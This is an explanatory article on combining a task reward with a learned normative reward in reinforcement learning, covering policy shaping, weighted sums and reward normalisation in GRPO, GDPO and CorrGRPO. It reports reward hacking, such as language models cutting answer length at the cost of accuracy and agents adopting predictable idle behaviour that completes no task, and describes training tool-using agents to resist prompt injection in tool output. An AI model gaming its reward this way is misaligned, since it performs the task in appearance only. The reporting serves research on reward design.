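# Combining a task reward with a learned normative reward in reinforcement learning: weighted sums and policy shaping

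## The two rewards and how an agent learns from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. People have used the method for board games, robots, online advertising and, more recently, training language models. The reward usually measures progress on a task, so the agent will be polite or careful only where that increases the reward.

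Some researchers therefore give the agent a second reward that measures how acceptable each action is by a society's norms. This reward can come from a classifier, a model that reads a description of an action and scores it. The designer can add the two rewards, with a weight on the second, and let the agent learn from the total. The alternative is policy shaping, in which the agent learns from the task reward while the second reward re-ranks its available actions at each step. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, tried this method with such a classifier and concluded that policy shaping balances the two rewards better than adding them does.

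### Learning from a single reward

Al Nahian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a post office robot that earns a reward for each form it stamps. The robot's state at any moment consists of the room it is in, the forms it holds and who is waiting at the counter. In each state it can take several actions, such as picking up a form, stamping one, walking to the next room or helping a customer. After each action, the environment returns a reward, say 1 for a stamped form and 0 for anything else, and the robot enters a new state. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state.

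What the clerk learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode (one working day, say), with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as near ones. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. Discounting favours quick routes to the goal, which matters when decent behaviour takes longer than the alternative.

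To choose well, the clerk must estimate what an action leads to as well as its immediate reward. The action value, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Picking up a form brings no immediate reward, but its action value is high because it leads to stamping, which is rewarded.

Q-learning estimates these values from experience. The agent keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. It takes an action, observes the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$, and corrects the old estimate:

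$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. The step size $\eta$ sets the fraction of this gap that each update closes. Suppose the clerk's estimate for picking up a form is 0.5, picking it up gives a reward of 0, and the best next action, stamping, has an estimated value of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.549. After many repetitions, the estimates for the steps that lead up to stamping also reflect its value. The agent can then choose the action with the highest Q-value, except for an occasional random action to explore.

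Other agents learn the policy directly. A neural network reads the state and puts out one logit for each action, an unnormalised score that may be any real number, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for stamping, walking and helping give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Doubling all three doubles those differences and raises the probability of stamping to 87%.

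Actor-critic learning trains such a network, the actor, alongside another network, the critic, which estimates the expected return. The learning rule makes an action more probable in a given state if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. Al Nahian and colleagues built their agents this way. Either method gives the agent a number for each available action at every step, a Q-value or a logit, and policy shaping works on these numbers.

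### The clerk who could also help

Environmental reward is the number the environment returns after an action, and it measures only progress on the task. The clerk receives a reward of 1 for each stamped form. Helping a customer who cannot find the right form is not part of the task, so it earns a reward of 0.

Helping the customer before stamping also lowers the clerk's return. Suppose ten forms are ready, each takes one step to stamp, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the clerk starts stamping at once, its return is 9.56. If it first spends three steps on the customer, every stamp comes three steps later and the return drops to 9.28. The clerk loses a little over a quarter of the reward for one form and gains nothing, so a clerk that learns well leaves the customer waiting. Helping after the last stamp wouldn't lower the return, but nothing in the reward favours it either. The learning method has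 worked correctly, since it found the best policy for a reward that doesn't depend on whether customers are helped.

Normative reward is a number that measures how acceptable an action is by a society's norms. Helping the customer should score high, and shoving past the customer should score low. The agent computes this number itself by passing a description of its action through the normative classifier, so Al Nahian and colleagues call it intrinsic, in contrast to the extrinsic reward from the environment.

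One argument for keeping the two rewards separate, rather than writing both concerns into one, is that different people can specify them. Whoever runs the post office can specify what a stamped form is worth without a theory of courtesy. The classifier's makers don't need to know about post offices. They train it once on general examples and can then apply it wherever someone can describe the available actions in words. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that learning from demonstrations lacks this advantage, because people have to show the good behaviour again for each new task. They add that a demonstration does not necessarily convey how important it is *not* to do certain things. Keeping the rewards separate also lets the designer adapt the agent to a society with other norms by replacing the classifier and leaving the task reward as it was. Problems are also easier to diagnose from two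 separate numbers than from one total, in which more helping can mask worse stamping.

A replaceable classifier can also be misused, since anyone who flips the sign of its output gets an agent that prefers unacceptable actions. A more theoretical objection to separating the two rewards comes from the reward hypothesis, which much work in reinforcement learning assumes. The hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. If that is right, some single reward captures the proper mix of stamping and helping, and the separation is only a convenience for designers who do not know what that reward is. But the hypothesis does not imply that this reward is a weighted sum of the two.

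### A classifier trained on a comic strip

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained the classifier on *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant is a boy who behaves well and Goofus is one who behaves badly, so sentences about Gallant are labelled normative and sentences about Goofus non-normative. The dataset contains 1,387 sentences. The researchers replaced the boys' names with pronouns because a model could otherwise label every sentence correctly from the name alone.

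They used half of the sentences to fine-tune BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of general text. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a small set of examples for one purpose. Given a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing", the fine-tuned model outputs two logits, $L_{\text{norm}}$ for the label "normative" and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$ for "non-normative". A softmax converts the logits into probabilities that depend only on their difference, so $L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}}$ is a convenient single score. The score is 0 when the model assigns both labels equal probability, and a score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the action is normative.

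The classifier correctly labelled 90.8% of sentences from the comic that were not in its training set. Twenty people who labelled sentences from the strip agreed with the strip's own labels on 81.8%. The difference may reflect familiarity more than moral insight, because the classifier had learned the conventions of this one strip, while the people applied their own.

The classifier faces a harder test on text from a new source, such as descriptions of an agent's actions in a post office. Frazier and colleagues used phrases from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of story plots, and sentences from fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Doctor Who*. Five people labelled each item. Al Nahian and colleagues later cited the results as 83% and 85% for zero-shot transfer, meaning that the classifier had seen no labelled examples from the new collection. In the 2019 tables, however,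 scores that high appear only after further training on the new texts. XLNet, in the table below, is another language model from the same period, which the researchers fine-tuned in the same way.

| Test sentences | Model | Trained on the comic only | After further training on the new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus and Gallant* | BERT | 90.8% | – |
| *Goofus and Gallant* | XLNet | 84.6% | – |
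| *Plotto* | BERT | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| *Plotto* | XLNet | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | BERT | 65.0% | 87.4% |
| Science fiction | XLNet | 73.1% | 83.9% |

Even the 74.1% overstates how well the classifier works. The precision and recall in the same tables imply that about three quarters of the *Plotto* phrases have the same label, so giving every phrase that label would be right about as often. BERT's labels do carry some additional information, since they correlate with the human ones (a coefficient of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For science fiction, the more common label covers about 62% of the sentences, and BERT's 65.0% is barely above that. The researchers had also discarded the items on which their labellers disagreed, which left 555 phrases and 445 sentences that people found easy to label. The 2021 agents used a classifier with no training beyond the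 comic, so the left-hand column of percentages applies to them, and some misjudged actions were to be expected.

The classifier's norms come from the strip. Frazier and colleagues describe them as Western and specifically American. They are also norms for children, as the editors of one magazine saw them. Al Nahian and colleagues do not claim that these norms are universal, and they caution that what was once considered normative may not be now.

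*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) returns to the comic, using strips from 1995 to 2017. BERT now labelled 94% of unseen sentences correctly. An off-the-shelf sentiment model, which judges whether a text sounds positive or negative, labelled only 62% correctly, so BERT is detecting more than a positive tone. However, BERT's accuracy was only 73% on the 819 sentences that came with usable pictures. It had 655 training sentences there, compared with 832 in the text-only run, but a fifth less data is a weak explanation for a gap of 21 points.

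The two labels are also coarse. In one sentence that was hard for the 2025 classifiers, a boy admits to his father that he has probably broken the camera, and apologises. Breaking it was bad and owning up was good, but the strip's scheme allows only one label. The researchers therefore added labels for the principle at stake, from a list of 27 values. Crowd workers agreed only moderately on which principle applied, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. In a check of 100 cases, human reviewers accepted at least one of its two suggestions 93% of the time.

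One early source of normative scores was a small model fine-tuned on one comic. In 2025 and 2026 the scores come mostly from much larger models, either reward models trained on the preferences of people or other AI systems, or general-purpose language models that judge a described action against a set of principles. The argument about how to combine the score with a task reward does not depend on which model supplies the score, although a better score makes any method of combining look better.

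### Curiosity, coaching and norms

The normative reward is intrinsic in a different sense from exploration and curiosity bonuses, which reinforcement learning has long called intrinsic rewards. Those bonuses reward the agent for reaching states that are new to it or that it cannot yet predict. They are a means of leading it to environmental rewards it might otherwise never find, and they normally shrink as the environment grows familiar. A post office clerk agent that has opened every drawer earns no further exploration bonus for opening drawers, but its normative reward for helping a customer in need is as large for the hundredth customer as for the first.

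Human feedback can also be a means of earning the environmental reward. According to Al Nahian and colleagues, policy shaping began as a way to bring a person's preferences among actions into reinforcement learning. A trainer who knows where the forms are might steer the clerk towards the back room. This advice saves time, but the environmental reward would have led the clerk there anyway, and the clerk no longer needs the trainer after learning the job. A normative score can permanently disagree with the environmental reward, in which case it is an additional objective rather than guidance towards the original one.

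### The case for policy shaping

Al Nahian and colleagues doubt sums for two reasons. The two rewards may differ in scale, and a sum is hard to tune because the policy can favour one reward over the other or settle on a compromise that is neither normative nor able to complete the task. Policy shaping trains on the environmental reward as usual and applies the normative criterion only when the agent chooses an action. The argument that a designer should therefore re-rank actions instead of adding rewards needs four premises.

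1. The scales of the two rewards are not comparable. One counts stamped forms, in whatever units the designer picked. The other is a difference of logits, whose size depends on how a classifier came out of its training. This premise does little work alone, since a weight can convert any unit into any other.

2. A weighted sum fixes an exchange rate between them. If the agent learns from $r_{\text{env}} + w\,r_{\text{norm}}$ with $w = 0.5$, an action with a normative score of 2 is worth exactly one stamped form. It is worth that whether the customer has lost a pen or is having a heart attack, unless the classifier's score reflects the difference.

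3. That rate is hard or impossible to set well. With $w$ too low the clerk ignores the customers, and with $w$ too high it may never get round to the forms. "Hard" and "impossible" are very different claims. If the rate is merely hard to find, a designer can train more agents with more values of $w$ and keep the best one. If it is impossible, then no value of $w$ produces the behaviour the designer is after, and no amount of tuning will help.

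4. Re-ranking needs no such rate. The environmental reward stays in its own units and the agent learns the task from it, while the normative score only changes which of the available actions the agent is likely to take. The premise fails if somebody still has to choose how strongly the score may move those probabilities, because that strength would then be an exchange rate under another name.

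## Scale, frequency and weight when rewards are added

With a weighted sum, the agent receives a single reward at every step:

$$R = R_{\text{env}} + w\,R_{\text{norm}}$$

The weight $w$ is the designer's only control over the balance between the task and the norms. When it doesn't produce the intended behaviour, researchers often blame a difference in scale between the rewards. "Scale" can mean how large each reward is, how often it is given, or how much it varies between behaviours.

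### Size, frequency and spread

The weight can convert one reward to the scale of the other. A designer who knows the range of both rewards can calculate this conversion before training starts.

Frequency is easier to miss because it doesn't show in any single reward. Suppose the clerk's day lasts 100 steps. The environment gives a reward of 10 at the end if the clerk has finished its work, and the classifier gives every inoffensive action a score of 0.1. The task reward is a hundred times larger than each score, but with $w = 1$ the hundred scores also add up to 10. A clerk that stands politely at the counter all day therefore gets the same total as one that finishes the work through actions that score 0. Discounting favours the idle clerk further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value at the start of the day is 6.3 for the small scores and only 3.7 for the final reward.

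The size and frequency of a reward affect what the agent learns only through the reward's spread, the amount by which it differs between the behaviours open to the agent. Suppose the clerk can either stamp steadily, for an environmental return of 10 and a normative return of 50, or stamp with pauses to help customers, for returns of 9 and 50.2. The normative returns are about five times as large, but they differ by only 0.2, while the environmental returns differ by 1. The clerk therefore prefers to help only if $w$ is above 5, when $0.2w$ exceeds 1.

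### A constant added to every step

It may seem harmless to add the same number to every reward, since that favours no action over another. It is harmless when all episodes have the same length. An episode of $T$ steps in which every reward rises by $c$ has a return that is higher by

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best if the episode length $T$ is the same for every policy, because every return changes by the same amount. The same is true in a task that never ends, where every return changes by $c/(1-\gamma)$. But if the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

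Suppose there is no discounting and the clerk's day ends when no forms are left. Steady work takes 20 steps and earns 10. Dawdling takes 60 steps and earns 9 because one customer gives up and takes a form home, so steady work is better. If the designer adds 0.1 to the reward at every step, steady work earns 12 and dawdling earns 15. If the designer instead subtracts 1 at every step, steady work earns −10, and a clerk that can end the day by walking out does better to leave at the first step, which earns −1.

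A normative classifier can easily introduce such a constant. The labels from *Goofus and Gallant* have no category for neutral actions, so the classifier has to score "he walked to the next room" somewhere between normative and non-normative. If most neutral actions score slightly above 0, the agent gets a small reward for almost any extra step.

### What normalisation equalises

The usual remedy for a difference in scale is normalisation. The designer subtracts a reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from the mean:

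$$\tilde R = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

After normalisation, both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalising each episode's total also removes differences in how often the rewards occur, but normalising each step's reward does not. Subtracting the mean from each step's reward also adds a constant to every step, with the consequences just described. A designer can avoid these by dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean.

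Normalisation does not remove the exchange rate between the rewards. Leaving out the means, the new sum is

$$\frac{R_{\text{env}}}{\sigma_{\text{env}}} + w\,\frac{R_{\text{norm}}}{\sigma_{\text{norm}}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{env}}}\left(R_{\text{env}} + w\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{env}}}{\sigma_{\text{norm}}}\,R_{\text{norm}}\right)$$

Normalising the two rewards only changes the weight in the sum. The new weight depends on how much the rewards varied in the data, not on how serious a violation is. Suppose the normative reward is −1 for an episode with a violation and 0 for any other. If half of all episodes contain a violation, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a violation lowers the normalised reward by 2. If one episode in a hundred contains a violation, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a violation lowers it by 10. The penalty is five times larger because violations are rarer, and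 the increase would be the same whether the clerk interrupts customers or injures them.

A more drastic remedy is to ignore the size of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO, which ranks the responses to a prompt and learns from the ranks. The argument is that people train reward models on comparisons of the form "A is better than B", so only the order of the scores is meaningful. A gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality between one pair of responses and no difference between another. Ranking avoids that problem, but it also discards information about how serious a norm violation is. The worst response is always one rank below the second worst, whether it is curt or dangerous.

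### GRPO normalises the total

Most of the 2026 evidence on adding rewards comes from language models, and the second reward usually concerns format, length or bugs, not norms. A program can check the format of an answer exactly, and one badly formatted answer is about as bad as another, whereas a normative classifier makes mistakes and norm violations differ in severity. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the arithmetic of summed rewards but weaker evidence about normative rewards.

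In these experiments the agent is the language model, its actions are the pieces of text it writes one after another, and the rewards usually arrive when the response is complete. The most common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. It dispenses with the critic. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the others:

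$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative one less probable.

With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them first and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Take a group of two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1), with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.707, so the advantages are (−0.707, 0.707). If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2), with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.414, and the advantages are again (−0.707, 0.707). The model therefore learns no more from a response that satisfies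 both criteria than from one that satisfies only one. The six possible pairs of totals produce only two different pairs of advantages.

This loss is limited, since the better response still ranks higher in its group. The lost information is how much this prompt should count compared with other prompts. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that all combinations of rewards with the same weighted total receive the same advantage. This follows from adding rewards, because a designer who gives format and correctness equal weights has already chosen to treat a point of one as equal to a point of the other.

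The effect on the weights is a stronger objection. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite GRPO's advantage as a sum of separately normalised rewards and find that each one carries an effective weight of

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose two unrelated rewards have the same written weight of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. Their effective weights are then 0.995 and 0.0995, a ratio of ten to one. The standard deviations also vary between prompts and during training, so the effective weights change even though the written weights are fixed. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reported that GRPO can, as a result, improve one objective at the expense of the others. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports the same problem in image generation, where a learned preference score was combined with a checklist of facts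 that the picture had to get right. The reward with the larger variance dominated the total, and the weights were very hard to tune.

### GDPO normalises each reward first

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group and only then adds:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A second normalisation across the batch of prompts keeps the totals from growing as the designer adds more rewards. Before this second step, the totals (0, 1) in the two-response example still give advantages of (−0.707, 0.707), but (0, 2) now gives (−1.414, 1.414).

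Another of their examples doesn't work. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so each has a total of 1. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the advantages are all zero. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the normalised values are equal and opposite, and they cancel when added. With three or more rewards, separate normalisation can produce non-zero advantages even when the totals are equal.

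They tested the method on tool calling, where a model must choose the right function for a request and fill in its parameters. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
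|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though by modest margins. Some other methods drop the division by the standard deviation, so the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) receive different advantages. Here, dropping it barely changed accuracy but reduced correct formatting to 0%. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the ranges of the two rewards suggest a more specific cause. When four responses are equally correct and differ only in format, dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges that difference to the usual scale of advantages. Without the division, it stays at 1, while differences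 in correctness can reach 6, so the format reward is too weak to matter.

Other groups have not found that GDPO is reliably better. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison on a later version of the benchmark. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the smaller model (33.82% against 32.55%) but lower with the larger one (35.58% against 36.27%). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, lists four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler baseline. One of those runs crashed and another ran out of memory, so these results reflect the implementation as much as the method.

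A drawback of GDPO is that the penalty for a violation varies from prompt to prompt, because the method divides by each group's standard deviation. In a group of eight responses, the penalty is 2.83 in normalised units when there is one violation, and 1.87 per violation when there are four.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the designer's weights and change only the denominator. They point out that the variance of a total is the sum of all variances and covariances of its parts, so the reward with the largest spread determines most of it. In their example of four responses and three rewards, the first two rewards rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.98, while the third is almost unrelated to them but varies much more. The third reward alone accounts for 91.1% of the variance of the total. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations:

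$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k (r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}}}$$

Here $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group. The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so every advantage in a group differs from its GRPO value by the same factor. The method changes how strongly the model learns from each prompt but not the relative weights the designer gave the rewards.

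They compared the three methods on programming problems with seven rewards, ranging from valid syntax to fast execution. With models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, GDPO's average score on four benchmarks was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's, and CorrGRPO's was 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than GRPO's. With 7 billion parameters, the averages were 47.3% for GRPO, 48.9% for GDPO and 51.5% for CorrGRPO. Much of the problem with summed rewards may therefore come from the size of the updates rather than the weights.

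### When one reward is easier to earn

Two rewards with the same units can differ in how easy they are to earn. Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a reward of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Writing less is easier than solving harder problems. With both GRPO and GDPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but neither method raised it above its starting level.

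A natural response is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried four values for this weight on a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, 85.6% of the model's AIME responses exceeded the length limit. They then repeated the test with a conditioned reward, which counts length only if the answer is correct. The table shows the share of AIME responses that were still too long after training.

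| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight on the ordinary length reward hardly changed the model's behaviour. At a quarter of the original weight, about 95% of its responses were still within the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty, as the model learns to earn the easier reward almost regardless of its weight. GRPO's normalisation probably makes the problem worse. When all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference to the same size whether the weight is 1 or 0.25.

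The conditioned reward avoids this because a group of wrong answers earns no length reward, so the model isn't trained to shorten them. At a weight of 1.0, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and GRPO's from 50.2% to 53.3%. More responses exceeded the length limit, a tradeoff that a designer who cares more about correctness would accept. Conditioning also made the weight a more useful control, since lowering it now relaxed the limit gradually. *What Broke & Why* also concludes from its failed runs that secondary rewards should count only once the answer is correct.

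For norms, the designer has to decide which reward depends on the other. If the normative reward counts only after success at the task, the clerk gets no credit for helping a customer on a day when it leaves forms unstamped. If the task reward counts only when there are no violations, the norms come first, but an agent that still breaks them in most episodes learns little about the task. Girgis and colleagues tried the second kind of arrangement with a model that plans a car's movements. The reward dropped to 0 after a collision, a departure from the drivable area or a similar fault. The model's overall score on real traffic scenes fell from 0.651 to 0.612 after training with GRPO on this reward.

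### Noise at full size

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences whether or not they mean anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a learned reward as the true quality of a response plus an error:

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \sigma_r^2 \approx \text{Var}(f) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

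If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, $\text{Var}(f)$ is small and most of the variation in their scores is error. Normalisation then stretches the error to a standard deviation of 1, so it affects training as much as a real difference would. When Li and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation for a learned reward on open-ended prompts, the model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. In mathematics, where the reward was exactly 0 or 1, the division made little difference. A normative classifier is much more like the learned reward than the exact one, because it scores every action and mislabels a good share of them on unfamiliar text.

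GDPO is especially prone to this problem because it normalises each reward separately. He and colleagues give an example with four responses from a model that has nearly mastered one reward and is still learning another. Normalisation turns random fluctuations of ±0.05 in the mastered reward into ±1.41. Only one response makes progress on the other reward, and it gets +1.73 for that. If the same response has a negative fluctuation in the mastered reward, its total is 0.32. A response with no progress and a positive fluctuation gets 0.84, so the model learns to prefer it.

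The most extreme case comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, who trained language models on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. Success earned 10 and failure 0. A small second reward went to the model whenever it predicted its next observation better than the one before, and over a whole episode this reward could change the total by at most 0.1. By any ordinary measure, 0.1 against 10 is negligible. But early in training every attempt in a group often fails, and then mainly the second reward $s_i$ distinguishes the attempts. With weight $w$, the advantage becomes

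$$A_i = \frac{w\,(s_i - \bar s)}{w\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weight on the second reward. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and every run ended with a success rate of at most 1%. The models had settled into behaviour that completed no tasks but whose results they could predict perfectly. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate returned to its level in training without the second reward.

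The change that fixed Wang's models had ruined the format in the tool-calling experiment. A model can learn to format its answers and still get better at calling tools, so increasing the format reward did no harm there. In the household task, by contrast, an agent could behave perfectly predictably instead of doing the task. Courtesy could accompany a task or replace it. A clerk that has not yet learned to stamp forms could earn its normative reward by standing politely and doing nothing, and a smaller weight on that reward would not help until it learns.

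Two further methods shift the weights during training towards whatever the model has not yet learned. The method of He and colleagues weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, which raised GDPO's accuracy with the larger tool-calling model from 35.58% to 36.62%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight by $(1-s)^{\kappa}$, where $s$ is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and $\kappa$ sets how strongly $s$ affects the weight. Their method gave more correct answers than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, each based on a single training run. They note that the model may still forget what it has already learned, and that a reward may fall short of its maximum because the model cannot do any better.

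For norms, the missing guarantee is a serious drawback. If an agent earns 98% of the possible normative reward and $\kappa = 1$, the method multiplies the normative weight by 0.02. An agent that had nearly stopped breaking norms would therefore have little incentive to keep following them. The weight would rise again only after the agent's behaviour had become worse.

### Security and road rules

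In two of these papers, the second reward is closer to a norm. Hu and colleagues trained agents that use tools on a user's behalf while attackers hide malicious instructions in the tools' output. One reward was 1 if the agent completed the user's task, and the other was 1 if the attack failed. The two can conflict, because an agent that avoids its tools is safe from attacks but can't do the user's task. In AgentDojo, the training environment, a model with 3 billion parameters was tested on only 21 tasks without an attack. It completed 11 of them (52%) when trained with GRPO and 20 (95%) when trained with CorrGRPO. No attacks succeeded against the GRPO version, and 1.5% succeeded against the CorrGRPO version. On a separate set of attacks, CorrGRPO lowered the attack success rate from 8.8% to 5.5% for this model and by about half for two larger ones. Both rewards were 0 or 1 and had equal weights,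 so a difference in units cannot explain why GRPO balanced them less well. Hu and colleagues did not test GDPO on this task.

Girgis and colleagues set the weights automatically during training. The designer states how often the agent may break each rule, and the weight on a rule rises while the agent breaks it more often than that and falls once it complies. Their car had to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction in 99% of scenes, while a further reward measured mainly progress and comfort. When they added the rewards before normalising, the weight on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the further reward fell almost to 0, but the car kept making more progress and missed the target for the drivable area. When they normalised each reward first, the car's behaviour soon changed in line with the weights. It made less progress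 along its route and stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes, which is well short of 99% but higher than the 88.7% it reached when they added the rewards first.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same combination for robots, normalising task rewards and safety costs separately and adjusting the weight automatically. It argues that a fixed penalty makes the balance between task and safety depend too heavily on a hand-chosen number. A permitted rate of violations is also a number that somebody has to choose, but it is easier to discuss than a weight because people can say what one violation in a hundred trips would mean. The rate still counts every breach of a rule equally. A wheel over the edge of the road and a car in a ditch are both departures from the drivable area, so a designer who wants to treat them differently has to write a separate rule for each.

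## When a weighted sum satisfies neither objective

Al Nahian and colleagues warn that adding the two rewards can produce a policy that is neither normative nor able to complete its task. They did not test this, since their agents that learn from a combined reward multiply the two signals instead. The warning is true in some senses and false in others. If it means, as it most naturally does, that the agent gives up part of the task and gets nothing in return, it is false for any agent that has fully maximised the sum.

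### What an exact maximiser cannot do

Let $V_{\text{env}}(\pi)$ and $V_{\text{norm}}(\pi)$ be the expected environmental and normative returns of a policy $\pi$. Expected return is linear in the reward, so an agent that learns from $R_{\text{env}} + w\,R_{\text{norm}}$ is trained to maximize $V_{\text{env}} + w\,V_{\text{norm}}$.

Suppose that $\pi$ has the highest total and that $w$ is positive. Suppose also that some other policy $\pi'$ does at least as well on both objectives and strictly better on one. Then

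$$V_{\text{env}}(\pi') + w\,V_{\text{norm}}(\pi') > V_{\text{env}}(\pi) + w\,V_{\text{norm}}(\pi)$$

because neither term on the left is smaller than its counterpart and one is larger. But $\pi$ has the highest total, so $\pi'$ cannot exist. This makes $\pi$ Pareto-optimal: no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. The weight has to be positive for this. At $w = 0$, a polite clerk and a rude one who stamp the same forms have the same total, and the agent may become either.

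A policy that exactly maximises the weighted sum therefore leaves a form unstamped only if doing so gains it some normative reward. The warning can still mean that the policy falls below the minimum the designer set for each objective, that acceptable policies exist but none is the best under any weight, or that learning stops before reaching the best policy.

If a policy exactly maximises a weighted sum with positive weights but misses the minimums for both objectives, then no policy can meet both, including one produced by policy shaping. A policy that met both would do better on each objective and so have a larger weighted sum, which is impossible. For example, suppose a post office clerk has 15 steps and can stamp one form or help one customer in each, and the post office wants at least ten of each. If both tasks earn the same weighted reward, every split has the same total, so the clerk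 may stamp eight forms and help seven customers, missing both minimums. Meeting both would take at least 20 steps.

In a worse case, a policy trained on the weighted sum meets the minimum required for one objective but not the other, whatever the weights, even though some other policy meets both.

### The violent route, the peaceful route and endless kindness

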